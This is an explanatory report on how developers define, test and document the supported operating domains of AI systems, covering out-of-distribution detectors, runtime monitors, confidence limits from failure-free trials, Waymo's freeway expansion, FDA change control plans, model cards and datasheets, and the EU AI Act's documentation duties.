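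One-class methods also draw a boundary around accepted input, using only examples of that input. A simple version measures the distance from a new input to, say, its fifth-nearest training example. If that distance is below 2 for 95% of ordinary inputs, the developer can flag anything above 2.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have adapted this idea to operating conditions. The method of Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, works as follows:

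1. Sort the recorded conditions into those inside the domain and those known to be outside it, and set aside some of the inside records for the last step.
2. Merge inside records that are too similar for the sensors to tell apart, so that an hour in one steady state doesn't count thousands of times.
3. Treat each remaining record as an anchor with a score of 1 that falls with distance. With one variable, the score at distance d is exp(−d²/2w²), where w is the anchor's width.
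4. Set the widths from the spacing of the data. The largest width is the median distance between neighbouring anchors times √(ln N), where N is the number of anchors. Isolated anchors get smaller widths.
5. Combine the scores α₁, α₂ and so on into one: 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…
6. Check the records known to be outside. If any has a combined score above a small maximum, such as 0.01, shrink the anchor that contributes most, and repeat until all of them pass.
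7. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold that excludes a stated share of inside conditions, such as 10%.

Suppose there are two anchors, at wind speeds of 10 and 12 m/s, each with a width of 1 m/s. At 11 m/s, each anchor gives a score of 0.61, and the combined score is 0.85. At 15 m/s, the combined score is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, 11 m/s is inside the domain and 15 m/s is outside.

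Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew. The computed domain erred on the side of caution. More than 99% of the test conditions it included were in the true domain. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of conditions resembling the recordings, it included only 59% of the test conditions in the true domain for the part of the system that handles vertical movement, and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recordings had missed large parts of the true domain.

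They also removed one region from the data and checked whether the new method would exclude it. A convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of the test points in that region, compared with 4.2% for the new method. The error fell to 0.55% after they labelled the region's recorded points as outside, but only a developer who already knows about the region can do this.

The method always produces the same boundary from the same data, whatever their order, so an auditor can reproduce it. Accuracy isn't its main advantage, since on simple artificial shapes it scored close to the best of the standard density and one-class methods.

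The boundary shows only where the developer has data, so a dangerous condition that appears in the recordings falls inside the computed domain unless someone labels it as outside. The method can be sensitive to its settings when data are sparse. In a test with five variables and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap with the true domain, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.029 with the default widths but reached 0.591 with narrower ones. A photograph has millions of pixel values, so detectors for images usually work with a much smaller set of numbers that the model computes.

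### Scores, thresholds and missed images

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector usually gives each input a score and flags it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the highest probability the model gives to any answer. If the bird app gives "great tit" a probability of 97%, the photograph passes, but if no species gets more than 20%, the app flags it.

Other detectors measure how far the model's internal features for an image are from those for the training images. Several use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features vary together. As *Quantitative structure–activity relationship to predict the anti-malarial activity* points out, leverage depends on the same distance, so these detectors are closely related to the chemists' rule.

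A higher threshold misses less out-of-distribution (OOD) input but raises more false alarms. If the app flags photographs only when the top probability is below 50%, it will miss many American robins. Raising the threshold to 90% would catch more of them, but would also flag good photographs of European warbler species that are hard to tell apart.

To compare detectors, researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass, then measure the share of OOD images that also pass. This share is a miss rate, called FPR@95. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image model that sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet-1k collection. The table gives the best detector's miss rate on some of the paper's test sets.

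| OOD test images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO, inspected to remove images of the 1,000 classes | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard, classes similar to the 1,000 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last set contains 655 ImageNet images that carried one of the 1,000 labels until annotators found that they showed something else, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. People had already accepted these images once, so they are harder than most OOD input that a system will receive. But the table's results overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because the best detector differs from set to set and a developer has to choose one in advance.

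Results also vary with the model. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), eight detectors tested on another model, ConvNeXt-B, missed between 3% and 28% of the iNaturalist images and between 69% and 81% of SSB-hard. With the top-probability score, ConvNeXt-B missed 27% of the iNaturalist images, while an older model, ResNet50, missed 43% in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). The widely used OpenOOD benchmark classifies iNaturalist as far from ImageNet and SSB-hard as near it, according to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026). A claim such as "the system detects 95% of unfamiliar images" therefore means little unless the developer names the model, the detector and the test images.

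A good score on an out-of-distribution (OOD) detection benchmark can be misleading. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that most benchmarks take their OOD images from a different collection, so a detector may be picking up a difference in how the images were made. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* attributes an inflated gain in OOD detection to dataset identity.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also found that naming exclusions can help software as well as people. Some models compare an image with written names, so a detector can check whether the image matches the name of an excluded class better than any supported one. Without excluded names, the best such model missed 71.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. With general dictionary words chosen to be unlike the supported classes, it missed 68.9%. With 20 close relatives of each supported class, listed by a language model, it missed 51.3%, and with the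 correct names of the excluded objects, it missed 6.0%.

Normally nobody knows the correct names in advance, so 6.0% is a limit rather than an expected result. The bird app might get closer to that limit than most systems, because ornithologists have catalogued American birds and the developer could supply the whole list.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of the photographs that users send to the bird app are OOD. The detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of ordinary photographs. Out of 10,000 photographs:

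| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. The detector is good by benchmark standards, but ordinary photographs are so common that the 5% it wrongly flags far outnumber the OOD ones. As with the sepsis alarm, the share of alarms that are right depends on how common the problem is. If 10% of photographs were OOD, about 68% of alarms would be right.

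A pass is much more informative. Only 5 of the 9,410 photographs that pass are OOD, or about 1 in 1,900, compared with 1 in 100 before the check.

This changes if the OOD photographs resemble supported ones as closely as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k do. A detector that misses 65% of them catches only 35 of the 100 and raises hundreds of false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms are right. Of the photographs that pass, about 0.7% are OOD, which is not much lower than the original 1%.

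A developer who publishes a detection rate should therefore also give the false alarm rate and estimate how common OOD input is in use. That estimate is often a guess, but with a range such as 0.1% to 2%, the buyer could still judge whether to expect mostly false alarms.

### Supported on paper but poorly learned

Hodge and colleagues draw three nested areas, using a traffic-sign detector for the European market as an example. The outermost area is everything the system could encounter in the world. Inside it is the operational design domain (ODD), and inside the ODD is the part the model has learned, which only approximates the ODD and has gaps.

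| Where the input falls | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A Chinese traffic sign | Name the exclusion |
| Inside the ODD, but outside what the model learned | A rare European sign with few training images | Collect more images or stop claiming support |
| In a gap within the learned area | A sign the model failed to learn because of the training settings | Change the training or stop claiming support |

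Both European signs pass a check of the operating conditions, because the car is on a permitted road in permitted weather and the signs belong there. An OOD detector might flag the rare sign because it looks unlike most of the training images, but it is less likely to flag the other sign, which may closely resemble them.

Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for both a sign unlike the training data and a sign the model failed to learn from that data. If OOD means only "unlike the training data", the second case is an ordinary model error. This narrower meaning is more useful here because collecting more pictures of a sign the model failed to learn may not help.

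Training data don't always fall entirely inside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in their runway dataset, found that only about 64% were inside the ODD, and removed the rest before training. A developer who skips this check may end up with a model that works in conditions it wasn't meant to support, and with less training data for the intended conditions than the size of the dataset suggests.

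### Three things to monitor

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the system is still inside its supported domain. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor that other researchers often confuse with one another, and they built a simple version of each for the runway detector.

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks the operating conditions. One such monitor used the aircraft's position and angle to reject an image if, for example, the aircraft was rolling by more than 10° or was more than 3 nautical miles from the runway.

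An input monitor checks whether a model's input resembles its training data. One such monitor measured the brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges in each image, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.

A model monitor looks for signs that the model is making an error. One such monitor compared values from the model's last layer with those the model had produced during correct detections. By this classification, most of the "out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors" in the benchmarks are model monitors, because they use the model's features or answers.

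The results below are percentages of all 2,212 undamaged test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| Model | 4.0% | 6.6% | 16.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 10.5% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught about half of all errors. But the monitors also rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught errors in about 8.2% of all images, only slightly less than the 9.7% that the monitors caught. The error rate among the accepted images was still 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without monitors.

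The model monitor did best, rejecting 10.6% of the images and catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject input outside the developer's claims even when the model would have been right. All three monitors were deliberately simple, and Dario and colleagues think they reject too many correct results for safety-critical use.

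The damaged images show that an input monitor can be too strict about one kind of damage and too lenient about another. With the heaviest fog, the model was right on about 71% of images, but the monitor rejected about 95% of them. With medium frosted blur, the model was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the monitor rejected only 19%, presumably because this blur changes the four measured properties very little. A tolerance test could have revealed both problems before anyone installed the monitor.

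The domain statement should specify which kind of monitor the system has, because "monitored" alone could mean any of the three. What the system does after an alarm is a separate decision.

### What an input check cannot guarantee

A list of exclusions covers only the inputs somebody thought of. Computed boundaries have a similar weakness. Christensen and colleagues compute a boundary with an adjustment that affects only the outside conditions someone recorded. They don't claim it will exclude other unsafe conditions, and they want experts to keep writing exclusions by hand.

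A developer cannot guarantee that a detector will have a low miss rate for every kind of unsupported input. Suppose a detector catches every American bird except the American robin. If all the unsupported photographs next month show American robins, its miss rate will be 100%. The same problem affects any detector that misses at least one kind of unsupported input. A detector that missed none would need an exact description of the domain, which the developer doesn't have. Any stated miss rate therefore depends on an assumption about what the unsupported input will look like.

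False alarms are easier to limit, because the developer has examples of supported input. The last step of Christensen and colleagues' method limits the share of supported conditions that the method wrongly excludes. This limit is guaranteed only if future conditions come from the same source as the calibration records. If a new camera makes every picture slightly darker, for example, the developer can no longer count on the limit.

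An input check also can't detect concept shift, where the right answer changes but the input doesn't. When the car software runs in a truck, the view of an obstacle may match thousands of training images, so it wouldn't trigger an input monitor even if the truck should already be braking.

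## What evidence justifies calling a domain supported?

A test drive can show that car software brakes too late in a truck, which an input monitor can't detect. The number of test drives the developer needs before adding trucks to the domain statement depends on what the developer means by "supported".

A testable claim includes a limit on the failure rate, the mix of cases it covers and a level of confidence. Instead of saying that the app "works well on European birds", which is too vague to test, the bird app's developer might claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the names it gives are wrong for daytime photographs that European users take with their phones.

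Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) ask for much the same in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on the European Union's draft AI Act. They compare an AI system to a kitchen knife trained on a selection of vegetables. A buyer would want to know how often it fails to cut a vegetable in a private European kitchen. The same knife would probably fail at a different rate in a commercial kitchen or a Chinese household.

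They want the limit to be based on an analysis of the harm that failures can cause. Pai's airport sign detector is allowed to miss up to 2 signs in 10,000, partly because it only backs up a pilot who is also looking for the signs. A detector used without a pilot would presumably need a stricter limit.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. A developer who sees 300 trials without a failure can claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, because a worse system would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

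Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 trials without a failure, and Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000 needs 15,000 signs.

Each failure raises the number of trials needed.

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Trials needed for 1% | Trials needed for 1 in 10,000 |
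|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 105,000 |

A test that allows no failures needs fewer trials, but it rejects many good systems. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half of a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of trials when the developer expects a failure rate of half the limit. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a system that fails 0.5% of the time and a 5% chance of passing one that fails 1% of the time, the formula gives about 3,130 trials. The system then passes with up to about 22 failures.

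Test results also depend on whether the people checking them notice failures. Medical researchers use the rule of three when no one saw a particular side effect in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to consider how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects. If the people checking the bird app notice only half of its wrong names, 300 tests with no observed errors support an upper limit of 2% on its error rate, not 1%.

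The trials must be independent too. As Pai points out, a model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating a test image adds no evidence. Similar images add little. Pai's detector gets 12 images of each sign. If one detection were enough and the misses were independent, a model that missed half of all images would miss only 1 sign in 4,096. But the images show the same sign in the same light, so whatever makes the model miss one may make it miss all 12. The developer should therefore count each sign as one trial.

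A developer who tests several models can also get a result with no failures by luck. Suppose a developer trains 14 models that each fail 1% of the time and tests each on 300 new cases. The chance that at least one model passes every case is about 50%. If the developer releases that model and reports only that model's test, the stated 95% confidence is false.

Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw the sample after training and keep all information about it from the engineers. For the same reason, they reject fixed test sets for certification. Once a set has commercial importance, nobody can rule out that some of it was used in training.

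### A good average with a weak part

Suppose a system has a 1% error rate on 95% of cases and a 20% error rate on the other 5%. Its total error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. The system would meet a 2% limit for the whole domain, but a user who works only on those 5% of cases would get a 20% error rate.

Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks and must miss no more than 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the system has to meet the limit for each group.

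A random sample tests small parts of the domain very little. Only about 15 of 300 random trials would come from a part that makes up 5% of use, and 15 clean trials support a limit no lower than 18%. The table shows the same problem, using invented results for the car software and a limit of 1%.

| Subdomain | Trials | Failures | Upper limit | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 1,200 | 2 | 0.5% | Yes |
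| Wet road, high sun | 225 | 0 | 1.3% | Not yet |
| Wet road, low sun | 75 | 1 | 6% | Not yet |
| All trials | 1,500 | 3 | 0.5% | |

The total meets the limit easily, but dry roads are the only subdomain with enough evidence when each is considered separately. The developer should therefore report trials and failures for each subdomain, including combinations of conditions likely to cause problems. The rule of three also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug research.

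A developer who needs 300 trials on wet roads with low sun can choose them directly from that subdomain instead of running 6,000 random trials. The developer then weights the results by the subdomain's real share, 5%, when calculating the total. Nessler and colleagues accept this kind of oversampling if the developer can justify the mathematics for the application.

The more subdomains a developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one passes by luck. If 20 subdomains all have a true failure rate of 1%, about one of them will get through 300 trials without a failure. The developer can require a higher confidence level for each subdomain, or retest the ones that only just passed.

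### Sampling from the declared domain

Two testers can measure different accuracy for the same system if they use different mixes of cases. Wiesbrock's model for telling cats from dogs is 90.7% accurate when the test set has the same ratio of cats to dogs as Germany. A tester who uses nine dogs for every cat would measure 86% and wrongly conclude that the model falls short of a promised 90%.

Nessler and colleagues want the developer to describe how to collect one random case, clearly enough that independent engineers would understand it the same way, because nobody can write down the probability of every photograph in Germany. For the car software, the instructions might be to choose a random minute from a year of daytime motorway driving by ordinary customers, then discard it if the rain or visibility was outside the limits. A tester who drives only on convenient weekday mornings would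 be sampling a different domain.

### How much old evidence counts

Suppose the car software has completed 30,000 motorway trials without a failure, and the developer wants to add motorway exits, which will make up 10% of driving in the new domain. The old trials support an upper limit of 0.01% on the failure rate for the other 90%. The software has not been tested at exits and might fail at every one, so the limit for the whole new domain is just over 10%.

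With 300 failure-free trials at exits, the overall limit falls to 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%. With 3,000, it falls to about 0.02%. Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so the combined limit has at least 90%. The developer doesn't have to repeat the motorway trials if the software and the motorway conditions stay the same, but they can't replace trials at exits.

The developer may believe that success on motorways is some evidence of success at exits. One way to include that evidence is to count each motorway trial as a fraction of an exit trial. If the fraction is 5%, 10,000 failure-free motorway trials count as 500 exit trials and support an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate at exits; if it is 0.5%, they count as 50 and the limit rises to 6%. Because the result depends heavily on the fraction, the fraction needs its own evidence, such as earlier extensions where the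 failure rate in the old domain predicted the rate in the new one.

The right fraction of credit to give old tests also varies by function. When car software moves into a truck, old tests of reading lane markings may deserve a lot of credit, but old tests of braking distance deserve none. Waabi's reported transfer between two trucks is a reason to give old tests more credit when software moves between similar trucks, but not when it moves between cars and trucks.

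### What simulation can add

Simulated trials are cheap, so a developer might hope to run a million of them and skip most of the real ones. However, a real failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce will be missing from the simulated results:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of cases that pass in simulation but fail in reality

The developer can estimate how often a case passes in simulation but fails in reality by recreating real trials in the simulator and comparing the results. If 300 such pairs include no mismatch of this kind, the rule of three puts its rate below 1%. Even a million simulated trials without a failure would then support only a limit of about 1% on the real failure rate. If the 300 real trials also had no failures, they would have supported that limit without the simulator.

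Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for showing that they are rare. Engineers can safely simulate a tyre bursting in heavy traffic a thousand times, then check the worst results on a test track. They can also run two versions of the software through the same scenes to see what got worse. Wiesbrock recommends combining statistical tests with simulation because labelled real cases take a long time to obtain. Nessler and colleagues also allow some synthetic samples, but they regard the gap between simulation and reality as an unsolved problem for certification.

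### A robotaxi service adds freeways

In November 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo began offering freeway rides without a safety driver to some paying customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Its robotaxis had previously served only urban and suburban roads, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). Executives said the company had tested on freeways for more than a year.

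Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo used the same software and sensors on freeways as in cities, and added closed-course and simulated tests for freeway conditions. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes tests of system failures, crashes and transitions between freeways and surface streets. The transitions needed separate tests because a car could drive well on both kinds of road and still handle the ramps between them badly.

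Waymo's public evidence included "millions of miles" of freeway driving with employees and guests, as eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports. This figure counts trials but not failures, and an upper limit on the failure rate requires both. Even with 5 million miles and no fatal crash, the upper limit would be 60 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, while the overall American rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles. Those miles could support a claim about common, minor failures, but not about deaths. Employees and guests may also have travelled at different times and on different routes from paying customers.

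Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human backup. The rule of three helps explain why. Most freeway miles are uneventful, so a developer needs a great many to observe the rare events that matter.

Waymo limited access to freeway rides at first. In an announcement that Human Progress reposted, it promised to offer them to more customers over time and later in cities such as Austin and Atlanta. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expanded operational design domain (ODD) on 21 November 2025, and asks the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

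By September 2026, Waymo (2026) was publishing data and methods covering 270 million autonomous miles, along with the criteria it uses to decide when its system is ready. This makes its overall safety claims much easier to check. But a total for all roads can't support a claim about freeways, because that would require separate results for freeway driving.

### Extending and withdrawing support after release

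Nessler and colleagues want a new test after any update to a model, not only after fine-tuning, so the domain statement needs a version number and a date for each claim. Suppose the bird app's developer allows errors in up to 5% of photographs taken at dusk.

| App version | Dusk photographs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Untested | None |
| 2.1 | Supported | 9 errors in 400 trials, which supports a limit of 4% |
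| 3.0, after retraining | Untested | The 400 trials used the old model |
| 3.0, two months later | Tested and found to fail | 31 errors in 300 trials |

The developer withdrew support for use at dusk when version 3.0 came out, before anyone knew that the new version was worse. If the developer had waited for proof of failure, it would have promised good results at dusk for two months without evidence.

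A system can also get worse without an update if its users or surroundings change. To check for this drift, the developer can label 300 random cases from each month of use. If the limit on the failure rate is 1%, a system within the limit will average three failures or fewer per sample. At a 1% failure rate, eight or more failures would occur in about 1% of samples, so eight is a reasonable trigger for suspending support and investigating. If the failure rate rises to 3%, the check has about a two-thirds chance of detecting the increase in any one month. Smaller increases take longer to detect. A subdomain that makes up 5% of use needs a separate sample.

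When failures are harmful, a developer should need less evidence to suspend support for a domain than to grant it. Wrongly claiming support exposes users to those failures, which is worse than losing a feature for a while to a mistaken suspension. Developers can't recall every copy of an old manual, so withdrawing support works best when the software itself displays the currently supported domain or switches off the affected feature.

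### Approving a change before it happens

Medical device makers often need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change to a device. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how to get that permission in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and it assesses their effects. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

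For example, a company might sell software that finds fractures in images from two makes of X-ray machine and plan to support a third. It could commit to testing the software on 500 new fracture images from the third make, taken at hospitals that supplied no training data, and to supporting that make only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is below 5%. That allows at most 16 misses. Because the company sets the limit before seeing the results, it can't decide afterwards that 20 misses are acceptable.

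The plan can't cover every change a company might want. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) says the permitted changes are limited, verifiable and within the device's intended use, such as support for a defined group of patients. The law firm King & Spalding reports that FDA, in a 2024 draft for medical devices in general, wanted plans to include "only a few, specific modifications". Al-Faruque's *PCCPs* (2025) reports that an FDA official advised companies to include only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

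FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier version of the AI guidance, has more detail on evidence. It recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. If a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, the comparison must use the existing device as it was before any changes under its change control plan. This stops a series of small changes from gradually becoming the standard for new devices.

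These plans cover only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. In October 2026, FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life was still a draft, and the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### When the tests cost too much

Developers can reasonably object that few could do this much testing. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each of 20 subdomains requires 600,000 trials without a failure. If a person needs two minutes to check each result, that is 20,000 hours of work. Nessler and colleagues accept that a large effort is unavoidable for many applications.

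Not every system needs such a strict limit. A bird app that is allowed to be wrong 5% of the time needs only 60 error-free trials for each subdomain. The developer can also support fewer subdomains. The rule of three doesn't depend on the size of a domain, so narrowing a domain saves work only if it leaves fewer parts that need separate tests. Cutting 20 subdomains to three would reduce the 600,000 trials to 90,000.

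A staged release spreads out the work of gathering evidence by collecting some of it during supervised or limited use, but early users bear some of the risk. This is easier to defend for a bird app than for a medical device. FDA has nevertheless asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before generative AI devices go on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that FDA's paper is for discussion and doesn't set policy.

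Some limits are too strict to verify by testing. To show that the railway system misses fewer than 1 person in 100 million, a tester would need 300 million trials for each group, all with a person on the tracks and none with a miss. The developer then has to add other protection, such as fences or a second kind of sensor, so that the model can have a looser limit. Multiplying the failure rates of two sensors is valid only if they fail independently, and thick fog might blind both.

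A developer who can't afford to test a subdomain can label it "untested" at almost no cost. The label is honest, but it makes it easy for the developer to sell a system for uses it has never tested. If most customers drive at night and the domain statement lists night driving as untested, the developer has passed the cost of testing on to them.

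## What must developers state, and what do they publish?

Writing "untested" next to a condition takes almost no effort, but developers often leave such labels out. Several research groups have designed forms that include a place for them, but using the forms is voluntary. The European Union and the United States have binding rules, but only for some kinds of system.

### What the forms ask

The model card covers a trained model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for datasets. The idea came from electronics, where manufacturers describe how each component performs and what they recommend it for. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM, proposed a longer form for AI services, which customers reach over the internet and which may combine several models. The form is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity,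 in which a company states in writing that its product meets a standard, usually after doing the testing itself. The Fraunhofer catalog covers a whole AI application.

| Form | What it documents | Main question about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | "Out-of-scope uses" |
| Datasheet | A dataset | "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" |
| FactSheet | An online AI service | "List applications or scenarios for which the service is not suitable" |
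| Fraunhofer catalog | A complete application | In which contexts "should the AI application not be used?" |

The FactSheet question appears in the security section, right after one about attacks and abuse, so a developer may consider only attackers and overlook trucks. Questions elsewhere in the form cover where the supplier tested the service and how it should perform on "data with different distributions". To cover trucks completely, a developer would probably need to mention them in all three answers.

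Arnold and colleagues filled in a FactSheet for an invented fingerprint service, and some of their answers are specific. The service accepts 500-dots-per-inch images from optical sensors. Images from other types of sensor give extremely poor results, and results are worse for children and people who have done manual work.

A careful buyer can also find gaps in the sheet. The supplier has tested the service only on call-centre employees, but lists banks among its past customers. In another answer, it reports no systematic differences between groups, based on a test with its own staff and other office workers. That test could hardly have revealed the problem with manual workers. The supplier gives an overall error rate of 3.7%, at the setting where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common, but no figure for the groups with higher error rates.

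Arnold and colleagues propose a sheet on which suppliers answer questions about their AI service. In an example with an invented supplier, the answer to a question about how it monitors the service for drift is "Proprietary". The proposal allows such answers because suppliers may want to keep details from competitors. The buyer at least learns that the supplier is withholding something, which wouldn't be clear from an empty field. Suppliers can add test results to a sheet but never remove them, though they can still leave out a bad result in the first place.

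Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, but dataset creators can still give very short ones. The datasheet for *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about satellite and aerial images, lists "N/A" under tasks to avoid. The creators may mean that every task is suitable, or they may not have considered the question. They suggest that developers could also train models on the dataset, so it would have been useful to at least warn against testing those models on the same questions, because the models might simply remember the answers.

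The datasheet in *AMPLIFAI* (2026), for a collection of liver scans, has a fuller answer. It rules out commercial use, attempts to identify individuals and the diagnosis of patients, and notes that the FDA has not reviewed or approved the dataset for clinical use. These are mostly bans and legal facts, which don't help a researcher judge whether a model trained on the scans would work with a different make of scanner. The creators answered "No" when asked whether anything about the dataset's composition or collection might affect future uses. That is hard to believe, because medical scans always come from particular patients and machines.

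In the Fraunhofer catalog, Poretschkin and colleagues ask for more evidence. The developer should measure how well the training and test data cover the application domain, if possible as a number. Their simplest method divides the domain into a grid and checks whether every cell contains data. For the car software, 12 speed bands, 5 visibility bands and a dry or wet road would give 120 cells, and an assessor could see which were empty. The developer must also set and justify target ranges for performance. A system that misses a target doesn't automatically fail the assessment, but the assessor must consider the miss in the overall judgement.

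Language models can now draft some of this documentation from a template such as the one in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. A model could probably suggest American birds as an exclusion for the bird app, but it could include the app's failure under street lamps only if someone had recorded the test. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want creators to think about a dataset's limits while they can still change how they collect and distribute it.

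### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as companies that sell software for screening job applicants. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) describes the same approach in the 2021 proposal, which banned some systems, set detailed requirements for high-risk ones and left most others largely alone. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

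Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, and sales and promotional material all count as evidence of that intention. Suppose the manual for a recruitment tool limits it to applications written in English, but the brochure advertises the tool for ranking candidates from all over Europe. The provider would have trouble arguing that applications in French were outside the intended purpose.

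The same article defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, recruiters might run French applications through a translation program first, or use the tool to decide which employees to dismiss. Such misuse is still foreseeable if the provider leaves it out of the manual.

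Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. Schuett describes the proposed version of this article as a backup, because a system can meet the Act's other requirements and still pose unacceptable risks.

Article 13 covers the instructions that the provider gives to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The instructions must include:

- the intended purpose
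- the accuracy that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
- known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people
- where appropriate, specifications for the input data

The list covers most of a domain statement, but it doesn't require the provider to distinguish tested failures from untested conditions. The recruitment company could write "accuracy may be lower for applications in other languages" whether it had measured a 30% error rate or had never tested those applications. An authority might find that sentence too vague, but the Act doesn't specify how precise the statement has to be.

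Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, including the intended purpose, the test procedures and results, the system's limitations, and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The provider keeps this documentation for the authorities and doesn't have to publish it. An outside researcher comparing the limits of ten recruitment tools therefore can't count on seeing the test reports.

These duties do not apply yet. Most of them would have taken effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

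Even then, Article 13 won't apply directly to software that drives cars or trucks, because Article 2 leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval laws. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

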